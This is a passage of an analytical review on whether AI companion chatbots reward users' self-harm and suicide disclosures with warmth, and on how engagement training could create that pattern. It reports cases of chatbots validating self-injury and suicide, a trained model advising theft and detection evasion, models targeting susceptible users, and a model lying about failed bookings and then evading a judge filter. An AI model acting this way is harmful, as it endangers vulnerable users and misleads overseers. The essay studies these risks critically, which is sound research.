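Researchers can use simulated users to test disclosures that are rare or too dangerous to study in real people. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, created nine simulated users with problems including depression, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. A clinical psychologist helped choose the profiles, and a language model played the users. Each simulated user first got to know a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend, then took it through a series of risky situations. Another model labelled the 1,674 exchanges.

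The published counts allow a rough calculation of ΔP. Some messages have more than one label and so appear in more than one row.

| What the simulated user wrote | Supportive or mirroring replies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something neutral or constructive | 717 of 814 | 88% |
| A harmful belief, such as being worthless | 622 of 649 | 96% |
| A disclosure of something unsafe | 54 of 56 | 96% |
| An intention or request to do something risky | 177 of 193 | 92% |
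| Hostility towards a person or group | 21 of 39 | 54% |

For disclosures, ΔP is about 0.08, so a supportive reply was only slightly more likely after a disclosure than without one. This estimate also rests on few cases. If four more of the 56 replies to disclosures had been unsupportive, ΔP would have been about 0.01. Replika also supported expressions of worthlessness and other harmful beliefs as often as it supported disclosures, so by this measure a user would get no more support by switching from one to the other.

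These numbers don't rule out a reward for harmful disclosures, because the "supportive" label covers a brief kind remark, a passionate declaration and an offer to help with something dangerous. The table wouldn't show whether Replika used its tenderest language after disclosures. Juneja and Lomidze also ran a program that identified the main emotion in each reply. Curiosity was the most common, at 40%, followed by caring, at 21%. It would be more useful to compare the share of caring replies after disclosures with the share after other messages, which someone could calculate from the data Juneja and Lomidze released.

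In the study, how often Replika's replies were harmful depended strongly on what the user had said. About 66% of replies to risky intentions were harmful, compared with 21% of replies to disclosures, and most of the harmful replies were supportive. Replika seems to have responded to dangerous plans much as it responded to everything else. This is a serious failure, but it comes from support that varies too little with the situation, and reinforcement would require support to increase with harm.

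Some replies show agreement more than affection. When one depressed persona described injuring herself to cope, Replika answered that if it distracted her from the pain, "then maybe it serves a purpose". About 6% of replies in the self-harm scenario were harmful, compared with 47% in the scenario about withdrawing from friends, where one harmful reply was "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

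When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, it gave harmful replies 36% of the time, compared with 15% for Replika. Both figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get such replies, because the scenarios were designed to provoke harmful replies and a model judged which ones counted as harmful. The model's judgement matched human judgement in about 87% of the exchanges they checked by hand.

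### As the danger increases

Warmth could also increase with the severity of the harm. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' replies to simulated users who had thoughts of suicide with their replies to those who had a suicide plan. Suicidal crises differ from nonsuicidal self-injury, but this is one of the few comparisons that test how replies change with severity.

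The researchers collected 960 conversations, each 20 turns long, with three Character.AI characters, Replika and four general assistants. A language model marked each reply for protective and harmful features. The table gives the average number of marks per conversation. One reply can count toward several rows. The last row combines the categories "advancing toward harmful action" and "harmful methods and instructions".

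| Feature of the replies | Companion apps: thoughts | Companion apps: plan | General assistants: thoughts | General assistants: plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonjudgmental listening | 6.83 | 5.72 | 11.32 | 10.76 |
| Validating harmful beliefs | 1.91 | 2.73 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Encouraging or assisting harm | 0.05 | 2.39 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

In the companion apps, listening became less common when the danger was greater, while agreement and practical help became more common. An evaluation that combined all three responses would make the apps appear to reward worse disclosures with more support. Separating them suggests that most of the change was in agreement and practical help, which are dangerous whether or not they reinforce anything.

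Agreement didn't rise for every chatbot either. It more than doubled for Replika and for Character.AI's "Best Friend", but fell from 3.62 to 2.32 for Character.AI's "Therapist". Only three characters were chosen from the millions on the site, so it's hard to say which pattern is more typical.

"Nonjudgmental listening" may also fail to capture some of the warmth. In one conversation, a simulated widow told Replika that she was about to end her life, and Replika wished her a peaceful night and said it would be there whenever she needed to talk. The judging model marked this reply as glorifying the act, validating harmful beliefs and minimising the danger. Those marks are reasonable, but the reply was also affectionate. Affection that accompanies encouragement of harm could increase even as good listening declines.

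Liao and colleagues warn that both the judging model and the simulated users may behave differently when a crisis is more explicit. The study included no conversations about ordinary subjects, so the results can't show whether the chatbots respond more warmly to a suicidal user than to someone discussing their weekend.

The general assistants listened more than the companion apps and did less harm. They gave crisis referrals in 83% of conversations where users had suicidal thoughts and 97% where users had a plan, compared with 5% and 18% for the companion apps. The assistants varied widely, however. Grok 4.3 was about as harmful as Replika, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much safer. Still, the results give no reason to think that a chatbot has to listen less to avoid encouraging harm.

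### Relief from criticism

A chatbot's replies could reward a disclosure by removing something unpleasant, just as self-injury can be rewarded when it ends an argument. The "Bully Cheerleader" on Character.AI shamed simulated users an average of 4.6 times per conversation when they had suicidal thoughts, but only 1.2 times when they had a suicide plan. If a real user found that reporting something worse made the insults stop, the relief could reinforce the report. Liao and colleagues compared separate conversations and didn't test this, and presumably few people would confide in a chatbot that bullies them.

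Ordinary assistants may show a milder form of this by criticizing people less when they are upset. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first judged the post as a story about somebody else, then replied to it as though the user had written it about themselves. When replying to the user, the models dropped between 28% and 46% of their judgments that the person had done wrong.

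The researchers then added a note about how the user had been feeling lately. On average, mentioning loneliness increased the share of missing judgments by 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Much of the effect therefore came from mentioning any emotion at all. Compared with joy, distress added only 2.5 points and loneliness about 5. These differences are small, but they're in the direction the reinforcement account predicts if people find criticism unpleasant.

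In a second test, which used unpopular opinions, models that had disagreed with an opinion often stopped taking a position when the user was sad or distressed, but they rarely switched to full agreement. Li and colleagues call this "evasive sycophancy". It could deprive a distressed person of useful advice without giving them much reason to come back.

These results don't show that people learn to mention distress to avoid criticism. Each test involved a single reply, and the posts were about quarrels and opinions, not self-harm. Some models also reacted differently when the user described the feeling in an earlier message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed when a background note mentioned the user's distress, but withheld 16 points more criticism when the user mentioned it directly. A disclosure might therefore affect a chatbot more than stored information about the person.

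### What users do afterwards

A large ΔP wouldn't show that users made harmful disclosures more often afterwards. Simulated users can't show this either, because their instructions determine what they disclose. A persona told to describe a plan will describe it no matter how the chatbot responds.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from conversations between chatbots and 19 people who had reported psychological harm from them. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages had features of sycophancy, so flattery and agreement were common whatever the subject. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, and in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts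 in about a third of cases.

The acknowledgement would be a contingent reward only if it were more common after suicidal messages than after other expressions of pain. Encouraging self-harm or violence is a different problem, and would be dangerous even if it happened once and the user found it unpleasant. The logs contain only 69 confirmed messages expressing suicidal thoughts, too few to learn much about how individual users changed.

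Moore and colleagues report that conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Affection might keep people talking, or people might exchange more affection when they are already absorbed in a long conversation. The finding also doesn't show whether people returned with more harmful disclosures.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, a 2025 classification of harmful chatbot behaviour, used user-reported data. According to Liao and colleagues, it identified sycophancy, reinforcement of negative thinking and substitution for professional care as recurring problems. Reports of harmful conversations can establish that such replies occur, but calculating ΔP also requires the ordinary conversations that users did not report.

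*When Chatbots Accommodate* provides the best existing evidence on later disclosures, although it was testing a different question, whether GPT-4.1's replies had changed because its users had. The mix of distress, requests for help, beliefs and ordinary messages did not detectably change over the four weeks (p = .58). If the chatbot's attention had strongly reinforced expressions of distress, their share should have grown.

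This is weak evidence against reinforcement, because people had only one conversation a week and GPT-4.1 often responded to distress with advice. An increase in a few users could also fail to show up in the average, and the categories don't distinguish harmful disclosures from other distress. But the same 110 people came back repeatedly, so researchers could check whether those who got unusually caring replies to distress one week expressed more of it the next, after adjusting for how distressed each person already was.

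## How optimizing for engagement could make warmth depend on harm

Training a chatbot for engagement could make it warmest after users disclose harmful behaviour, if warmth prolongs those conversations more than others. This could happen without any rule about self-injury. The argument is mostly arithmetic, and its assumptions may be wrong for any particular product. The numbers in the worked examples are illustrative.

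### Training on a single reply

A model's policy is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible reply to a message. With nothing to restrain it, training for engagement would leave the model giving the single most engaging reply every time, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For each message x, training then tries to maximize

average E(x,y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

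Here E(x,y) is the engagement that follows reply y, such as the number of further messages. π₀ is the starting policy and π is the new one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that difference. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from π₀ to increase engagement.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximizes this quantity:

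π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(E(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(E/β). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well.

The result is simpler if every reply is either warm or plain. Let p be the starting probability of a warm reply, q the probability after training, and G the engagement gap, meaning what warmth adds to engagement in that situation. Leaving out a constant, training maximizes

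qG − β × [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference, which gives

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × exp(G/β)

The odds of a warm reply therefore rise by a factor of exp(G/β). If warmth puts people off, G is negative and the odds fall.

For this to make warmth depend on harm, several things have to be true:

- Engagement is the whole reward, and the developer estimates it accurately.
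- Training gets close to the best policy.
- Warm replies to the same message are all equally engaging, and so are plain ones.
- The model can tell harmful disclosures from other messages.
- Warmth adds more engagement after harmful disclosures than after other messages.

The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. Someone who has just described an injury may well stay longer for a warm reply than someone who asked about dinner, but that is a guess about people that can't be derived from the mathematics.

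It is also hard to estimate accurately how engaging a reply will be. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For version 12, the program for estimating engagement rated the new version's replies higher 70.7% of the time on messages from users. Yet engagement per active user was 2.9% lower than with the previous version.

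The effect can be stronger if warm replies are not all equally engaging. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a similar result for agreement with false beliefs, in which the average of exp(E/β) for each kind of reply determines the change. That average gives rare, very engaging replies a lot of weight. Suppose 95% of warm replies are no more engaging than plain ones, while 5% are passionate declarations that add 4β. The average gap is only 0.2β. If every warm reply had that same advantage, the odds of warmth would rise 1.2-fold. With the uneven split, they rise 3.7-fold, and about three-quarters of the warm replies are now passionate declarations.

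### A contingency nobody specified

In the main example, the chatbot starts out equally warm to everyone:

| Message | Engagement gap | Warm replies before | Odds multiply by | Warm replies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful disclosure | 2β | 0.50 | e² ≈ 7.39 | 0.88 |
| Anything else | 0.5β | 0.50 | e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 | 0.62 |

ΔP has risen from zero to 0.26 because of a difference in how much warmth held people's attention. Nobody wrote a rule that harm should bring warmth, and the training never used the category "harmful disclosure".

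If the gap were 2β for every message, warmth would rise to 0.88 for all messages, harmful or not, and ΔP would stay at zero. The share of positive replies from Meta's characters rose from about 45% to 60% over the 15 versions, which could happen whether the gap was equal across messages or not.

Equal gaps can still widen an existing difference. If the probability of a warm reply starts at 0.2 after harmful disclosures and 0.1 elsewhere, a gap of 2β in both situations raises these probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, so ΔP doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

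Stronger training doesn't always increase contingency. The next table keeps the engagement gaps fixed and varies β. In the middle column, warmth keeps people talking in both situations, as before. In the last column, warmth drives people away from ordinary conversations as strongly as it previously kept them there.

| β compared with the main example | ΔP if warmth holds people everywhere | ΔP if warmth puts people off in ordinary conversation |
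|---|---|---|
| 4 times as large | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| The same | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| A quarter as large | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| A tenth as large | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If warmth always increases engagement, strong training produces a chatbot that is warm about everything, although it could still be more tender about injuries. The last column shows the worrying case. People who want a recipe may dislike being called "my love", and a model that learns this will be affectionate only towards people in distress.

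A developer can also reach the lower rows gradually. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), if each round of training starts from the policy the last one produced, k rounds have the same effect, in the idealized case, as dividing β by k. Four rounds could therefore move a chatbot as far as one round with a quarter of the β.

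### Counting tomorrow's messages

So far, a reply has earned credit only for the engagement that directly follows it. Now suppose a distressed user sends 25 messages a day and any other user sends 10. With ordinary replies, the chance that a user is distressed tomorrow is 0.2. Contingent warmth raises it to 0.4, perhaps because the user has learned that distress brings affection. The expected number of messages tomorrow is

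- 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 10 = 13 with ordinary replies
- 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 with contingent warmth

The three extra messages are the increase in the chance of distress (0.2) times the extra messages that distress brings (15). If the objective counts tomorrow's messages as fully as today's, they would offset a loss of up to three messages today. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for training over many steps, which replaces the immediate reward with the long-run value of a reply. With this formula, the engagement gap includes warmth's effect on later conversations, so the objective rewards replies that make distress more likely.

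It would pay just as well if users only *reported* more distress, because a message count can't distinguish the two.

Doubling the chance of distress is a much larger effect than Turner's diary study suggests for human support. If the chance rose only from 0.20 to 0.21, the gain would be 0.15 messages a day, or about 1%.

There is also reason to doubt that distressed people use chatbots so much more. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared 195 people with at least moderate symptoms of depression to 571 people with fewer symptoms. The more depressed group averaged about 238 conversations per person, and the other group about 246. The more depressed group did have more of its conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. (14.2% against 9.7%) and sought support more often. But the study counted conversations, which vary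 in length, and it compared different people. The example depends on the same person writing more on bad days than on good ones, which could be true even if depressed and other users have equally many conversations overall.

### Training replies and choosing versions

Meta's process shows why training on single replies can produce the contingency of 0.26 without rewarding the model for distress the next day. Nie and colleagues trained the model on fixed partial conversations and improved only the final reply. Their main reward came from annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. To help choose training examples, they also used the predicted chance that a user would write again within ten minutes. If a reply left someone more distressed the next day, the model would get no reward for the messages that person sent that day. The reply also couldn't change which conversation the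 model trained on next, because the developers had already chosen the set.

Meta compared finished versions by randomly giving users either a new version or the existing one for seven days, then measuring how often people engaged (breadth) and how much the active users did (depth). Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Image generation contributed to some of these gains, and nothing in Meta's account suggests that distress did.

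A week is long enough for the second effect to matter, though. In the example, suppose both versions get 13 messages per user on the first day, and then the contingent version gets 16 a day for the next six days while the other stays at 13. The contingent version would total 109 messages per user over the week, 20% more than the other version's 91. The developer would release it without needing to know what caused the difference.

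The lead would be that large only if every user responded to contingent warmth. If only one in fifty did, it would shrink to 0.4%, and other differences between the versions would usually decide the test. Such a test can also only choose among the versions it compares, while training on replies can adjust the model separately for each kind of message.

But small gains can build up over repeated tests, as they did for Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how AI agents studied Ash's conversations and rewrote its prompt, the standing instructions it follows. The company then tested up to three new prompts at a time on real users for about 48 hours and kept the one that brought the most people back the next day, if it beat the existing prompt. Only two of the eight rounds gave a clear result on their own. Together they raised next-day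 return by an estimated 13.2%, after correcting for the tendency of winning prompts to have benefited from luck.

The researchers acknowledge that return visits are only a proxy for getting better. They defend using it because the company can record visits without surveying users, and because people who engaged more with Ash also tended to improve more. Clinicians reviewed every new prompt, and the company rejected any that did worse on checks for safety violations and sycophancy. These are real safeguards, but they could miss warmth that depends on harm. That pattern shows only when replies are compared, and a tender reply to an injury and a brisk one to a good day could each pass inspection separately.

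### Incentives to change the user

A system can raise its score by doing its job better or by changing people so that the job becomes easier. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive to change people "hidden" when a system learns as if the incentive weren't there. A system that learns only from immediate rewards usually learns this way. They worried that a change in the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the measure of success stays the same.

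In one test, a simple program repeatedly chose between cooperating and defecting. Defecting earned an extra half point immediately, but cooperating added a full point to the next reward. Programs that learned only from the immediate reward nearly always defected, as the researchers intended. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. In large groups, the programs often came to cooperate. Selection had favoured programs that benefited from their own earlier choices, even though each still learned only from immediate rewards. Choosing chatbot versions by retention could similarly favour a version that gives up a few messages now but gets more from distressed users later.

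Avoiding selection wasn't a complete safeguard, because another learning method, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without it. A program that cooperates now probably also cooperated the time before, so its cooperative choices tend to coincide with good rewards from the previous choice. The program can then mistakenly attribute those rewards to its current choice. A chatbot that learns from its own traffic could make the same mistake. If earlier warmth brought talkative, distressed users back, a careless estimate might attribute their talkativeness to today's warm reply.

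Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that choosing a recommender also means choosing how it will influence its users. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. But judged by the tastes users started with, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared with 1.99. The short-sighted recommender also changed people's tastes, but less. Training a model on single replies might likewise change users, even though it doesn't reward the model for it.

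Both research groups built something exploitable into their simulations. Krueger and colleagues made interest in a topic grow whenever their news recommender promoted it, and Carroll and colleagues made some tastes easier to serve than others. The results show that a system can find such an opportunity through training, but not that one exists when users are distressed.

A system can also change its audience by driving people away. In the simulated news service, a single type of user usually came to dominate within a few hundred steps. A measure like Meta's depth, which covers only active users, can reward a system for driving others away. If everyone having an ordinary day stopped using the chatbot in the example, messages per active user would rise from 13 to 25, while total messages would fall by more than 60%. Meta's breadth measure would show the loss.

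### The two-way loop

If affection reinforces some users' disclosures and engagement reinforces the model's affection, the two processes can feed each other:

1. A user reports an injury and gets an unusually tender reply.
2. The tenderness makes that user more likely to report harm again.
3. It also keeps the user talking, so the next round of training makes tenderness more likely after harmful disclosures.
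4. Users then find a larger difference between the replies to harm and the replies to everything else, which strengthens the second step.

Developers have a commercial reason to keep retraining a model on its users' conversations, because recent conversations make better training material. Nie and colleagues trained one model on messages users sent to the latest version and another on messages sent to earlier versions. The first model had 10.6% greater engagement depth and 1.6% greater engagement breadth.

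More disclosures wouldn't matter in the idealized formula, which optimizes the policy for each message separately. But a real model has limited capacity, so common messages are likely to influence it more than rare ones. Meta removes near-duplicates and filters conversations for safety before training, which could weaken this influence. If the filter removes harmful disclosures, engagement training can't use them directly, though the model might still respond to them as it learned to respond to milder expressions of distress.

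The loop also doesn't have to escalate. The share of replies that are warm can't exceed 100%, and users may tire of them. The researchers at Slingshot AI expect that gains could shrink as users and prompts change together, and say that nobody yet knows whether such a process settles or oscillates.

### When the mechanism fails

The effect reverses if warmth helps distressed people end the conversation, since someone who feels comforted might put the phone down and sleep. If warmth changed engagement by −0.5β after harmful disclosures and +0.5β elsewhere, the probability of a warm reply would go from 0.50 to 0.38 after harmful disclosures and to 0.62 elsewhere, so ΔP would be −0.24. Engagement training would then make the chatbot less warm to people in trouble. This wouldn't reward disclosures, but it could leave people without comfort when they need it.

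Something other than warmth might also keep people in a conversation longer. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people stayed much longer when the chatbot hinted that it had something left to say than when it made a needy plea. A model trained on those reactions would learn to drop such hints when users try to leave.

Habituation would shrink both gaps in the main example. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the friendlier chatbots lost 62% of their early lead in how engaging people found them. If both gaps shrank that much, ΔP would be 0.13 instead of 0.26. But developers often train on brief interactions, which wouldn't show this decline. Kirk and colleagues warn that short-term preferences overstate how much people will like the friendlier chatbots later.

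Safety training can leave little for engagement optimization to amplify. Shapira and colleagues point out that the probability of a behaviour barely changes when the starting policy almost always or almost never produces it. If a chatbot initially replied warmly to every kind of message 98% of the time, the original gaps would create a ΔP of only 0.01. If safety training had reduced a very tender kind of reply to one in a thousand, a gap of 2β would raise it to about seven in a thousand.

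That protection depends on how hard the developer optimizes. If β were a quarter as large, the model would give the same rare reply about 75% of the time. Safety training may also not discourage the reply in the first place, because an affectionate message to someone who is hurt breaks no obvious rule. Even when the behaviour is plainly harmful, starting from a safety-trained model may not prevent it, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

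## What models learn when trained or selected on user reactions

The experiment closest to this mechanism rewarded models for user approval rather than engagement. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom approved of replies that encouraged them to do something harmful. The models learned to encourage those users while treating the others properly. The evidence from real users is mostly newer but less direct, because it shows what people like or return to but little about how a model's replies to distress changed.

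### Training on simulated approval

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In a setting called "therapy-talk", it read a short profile of a user and a message about a problem, then wrote a single reply. The twelve kinds of problem included drinking, gambling, theft and violence, but not self-injury. Each round of training had four steps:

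1. The model replied to 160 opening messages.
2. A separate copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the ten best-rated replies as if they had received a thumbs-up, and the ten worst-rated as if they had received a thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the model to make replies like the first ten more probable and replies like the last ten less probable, then started again with the adjusted model.

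Training continued until the ratings stopped rising. The evaluation used the version with the highest ratings, because a developer would probably choose that one. The experiment therefore combined training on approval with a simple form of selection between versions.

At first, every simulated user wanted encouragement. The untrained model gave them almost no problematic replies, but harmful encouragement appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling problem, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever, advised her on avoiding detection and told her it was proud of her.

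Most of that reply is agreement and practical help. The last part is affectionate, but Williams and colleagues scored replies for harm and didn't measure whether the replies became more affectionate. Because the users were simulated, the experiment also can't show how the model's replies might change a person.

### How the model found susceptible users

Not all real users would reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues next divided the simulated users into two groups. "Gameable" users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged the harmful behaviour, and the rest preferred sound advice. Their profiles described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in that group and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else.

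The formula for engagement training predicts this pattern when a kind of reply attracts some users and puts off others. The selection step may also have contributed to it. In a batch of 160 conversations, a group making up 2% of users would account for about three. If the replies in those three conversations earned unusually high ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the ten positive examples, so the group could influence training much more than its share of users suggests.

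The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy. The researchers therefore tried other ways of distinguishing the groups, with equal numbers of gameable and other users:

| What distinguished gameable users | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Fairly clear signs in the message, with no profile | Harmful encouragement, faster than with the original profiles |
| Faint signs in the message, with no profile | Little ability to tell the groups apart in one turn, but no trouble in two |
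| Nothing until the conversation was under way | Harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others |
| Favourite colour, given in the profile | Harmful encouragement of users who liked red, faster than with the original profiles |

The researchers suspect that describing someone as gullible had made the model more cautious, so it took longer to learn that encouragement earned good ratings. In the third variation, about one in five harmful conversations (20 ÷ 95) involved a user who wouldn't reward the harm. A model that can't reliably identify susceptible users may therefore harm others as well.

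The favourite-colour result suggests that a model can use any characteristic that correlates with ratings. A message about self-injury is a much clearer sign than a favourite colour. If people who send such messages reward tenderness more than other users do, a model could probably learn to be more tender towards them, but the experiment can't show whether they do.

### Tests and safeguards that failed

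Williams and colleagues then tested the trained models on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language. Many scored about the same as before training, even when every simulated user in training had been gameable. The therapy-talk model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The benchmarks contained no users like the ones the model had learned to encourage, so nothing in them prompted it to behave badly.

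Checking a sample of real conversations might not reveal the problem either. If 2% of users are gameable, a random sample of 100 conversations has about a 13% chance of including none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰). A reviewer who found one or two harmful replies might take them for ordinary mistakes. Reviewers could do better by comparing replies to different kinds of user, but they would have to know which difference to look for.

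The researchers tried two kinds of safeguard during training. The first was mixing in examples from existing safety datasets. These examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But they improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests could have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

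The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale. They also tried using the rejected replies as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In therapy-talk, the judge removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that passed the filter.

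In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a broken tool. Without a filter, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding a filter stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which earned better ratings than admitting the error and was harder for the judge to recognise. Unusually tender replies could be even harder to filter because they break no obvious rule.

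The researchers asked a model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had never included written reasoning. This is weak evidence of any intention to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply. But it suggests that a developer who checked the reasoning for an admission of manipulation would usually find a kind-sounding justification instead.

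### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

The most obvious objection is that a language model played the users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harm. They concede that the ratings don't represent users in general, but argue that the result matters if even a few real people approve of replies that hurt them. It seems plausible that some people would approve of harmful validation and flattery, but it is still a guess that they would reward tenderness after self-injury. A simulated user told to reward tenderness wouldn't be evidence that real people do.

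Other researchers have more confidence in simulated users. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) points to a growing body of work that regards them as a promising way to improve language models. But a simulation could predict average opinions well and still be wrong about the few people who matter most here.

Williams and colleagues found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B. In early trials, they also rewarded results over as many as ten turns, which could encourage manipulation because the model could benefit from influencing the user's later ratings. This did not produce significantly more manipulation than rewarding results over one or two turns, but the training was unstable, so the finding is poor evidence that longer-term rewards are safe.

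A later study found more mixed results. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three of the same settings, with equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmful each model's behaviour became towards gameable users than towards the rest. In therapy-talk, this difference was much smaller for larger models (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm). It was greater for larger models in the other two settings, where users asked for advice about trying something harmful or discussed politics (0.81 and 0.72).

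Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to how each setting presented the model's role and the user. In therapy-talk, the model acted as a therapist and was given an explicit description of the user's vulnerability. In the other settings, it acted as a general assistant and had to infer from the user's writing style what would earn a good rating. These other settings are relevant here because people often confide in general assistants. However, a disclosure of self-injury is explicit and might prompt a capable model to take more care.

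The training methods also differed. Williams and colleagues picked the best and worst replies from a large batch, so a rare harmful reply could enter training if it earned a high rating. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, which mostly strengthened what the model already tended to write. Nie and colleagues eventually adopted a variant of this second method for Meta's chatbot characters because it brought more engagement. The second method might make a sudden turn to encouraging harm less likely, but it would offer less protection against excessive tenderness, which chatbots already produce without special training.

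The follow-up also found that larger models in therapy-talk could often earn ratings as high with much safer replies as with harmful encouragement, for instance by improving their tone. This supports the view that a chatbot can please people without endorsing what they want to do. But if improving tone is the safer way to earn approval, training may push a model towards warmth. The study didn't test whether that warmth depended on the user's distress.

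All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest had 27 billion parameters. The models that people confide in at the end of 2026 are far more capable. They may be better at recognising when encouragement is dangerous and at working out what a particular user wants to hear. Because size had opposite effects in different settings, it would be unwise to assume that newer models are safer or less safe.

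### What real users prefer

Real people tend to reward agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions about 50% more than humans did. They also showed the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions in 18 categories, including self-harm. On average, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

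The 47% leaves out replies that neither clearly affirmed the action nor clearly objected. For a typical model, only about 1,400 of its 6,560 replies to these statements did either, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of the total (0.47 × 1,432 ÷ 6,560). The 47% is also an average across everything from irresponsibility to deception, so it doesn't show how often the models endorsed self-harm.

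Cheng and colleagues tested how users respond to such agreement in two experiments with 1,604 people in total. Half the participants read about someone else's quarrel and a chatbot's reply to it. The others spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or didn't. In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot also felt 25% more in the right than the comparison group and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

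A reward based on ratings or return visits could therefore favour replies that leave people worse at resolving their quarrels. However, the experiments measured only whether participants intended to return, not whether they did. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose fairly minor conflicts. Someone who has just self-injured may want comfort more than to hear that they were right, and the experiments didn't compare those two wishes.

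Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied ratings from people using Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in everyday life. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a risk of severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

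The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was still above average when users had apparently come to believe something false. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs, probably because users often expressed regret in those conversations.

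Regret can lower a rating only if the user feels it before giving the rating. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the study couldn't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the kind of model that developers use to score replies during training, in this case one trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the scoring model choose from increasingly large samples. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen hardly changed as the samples grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured them.

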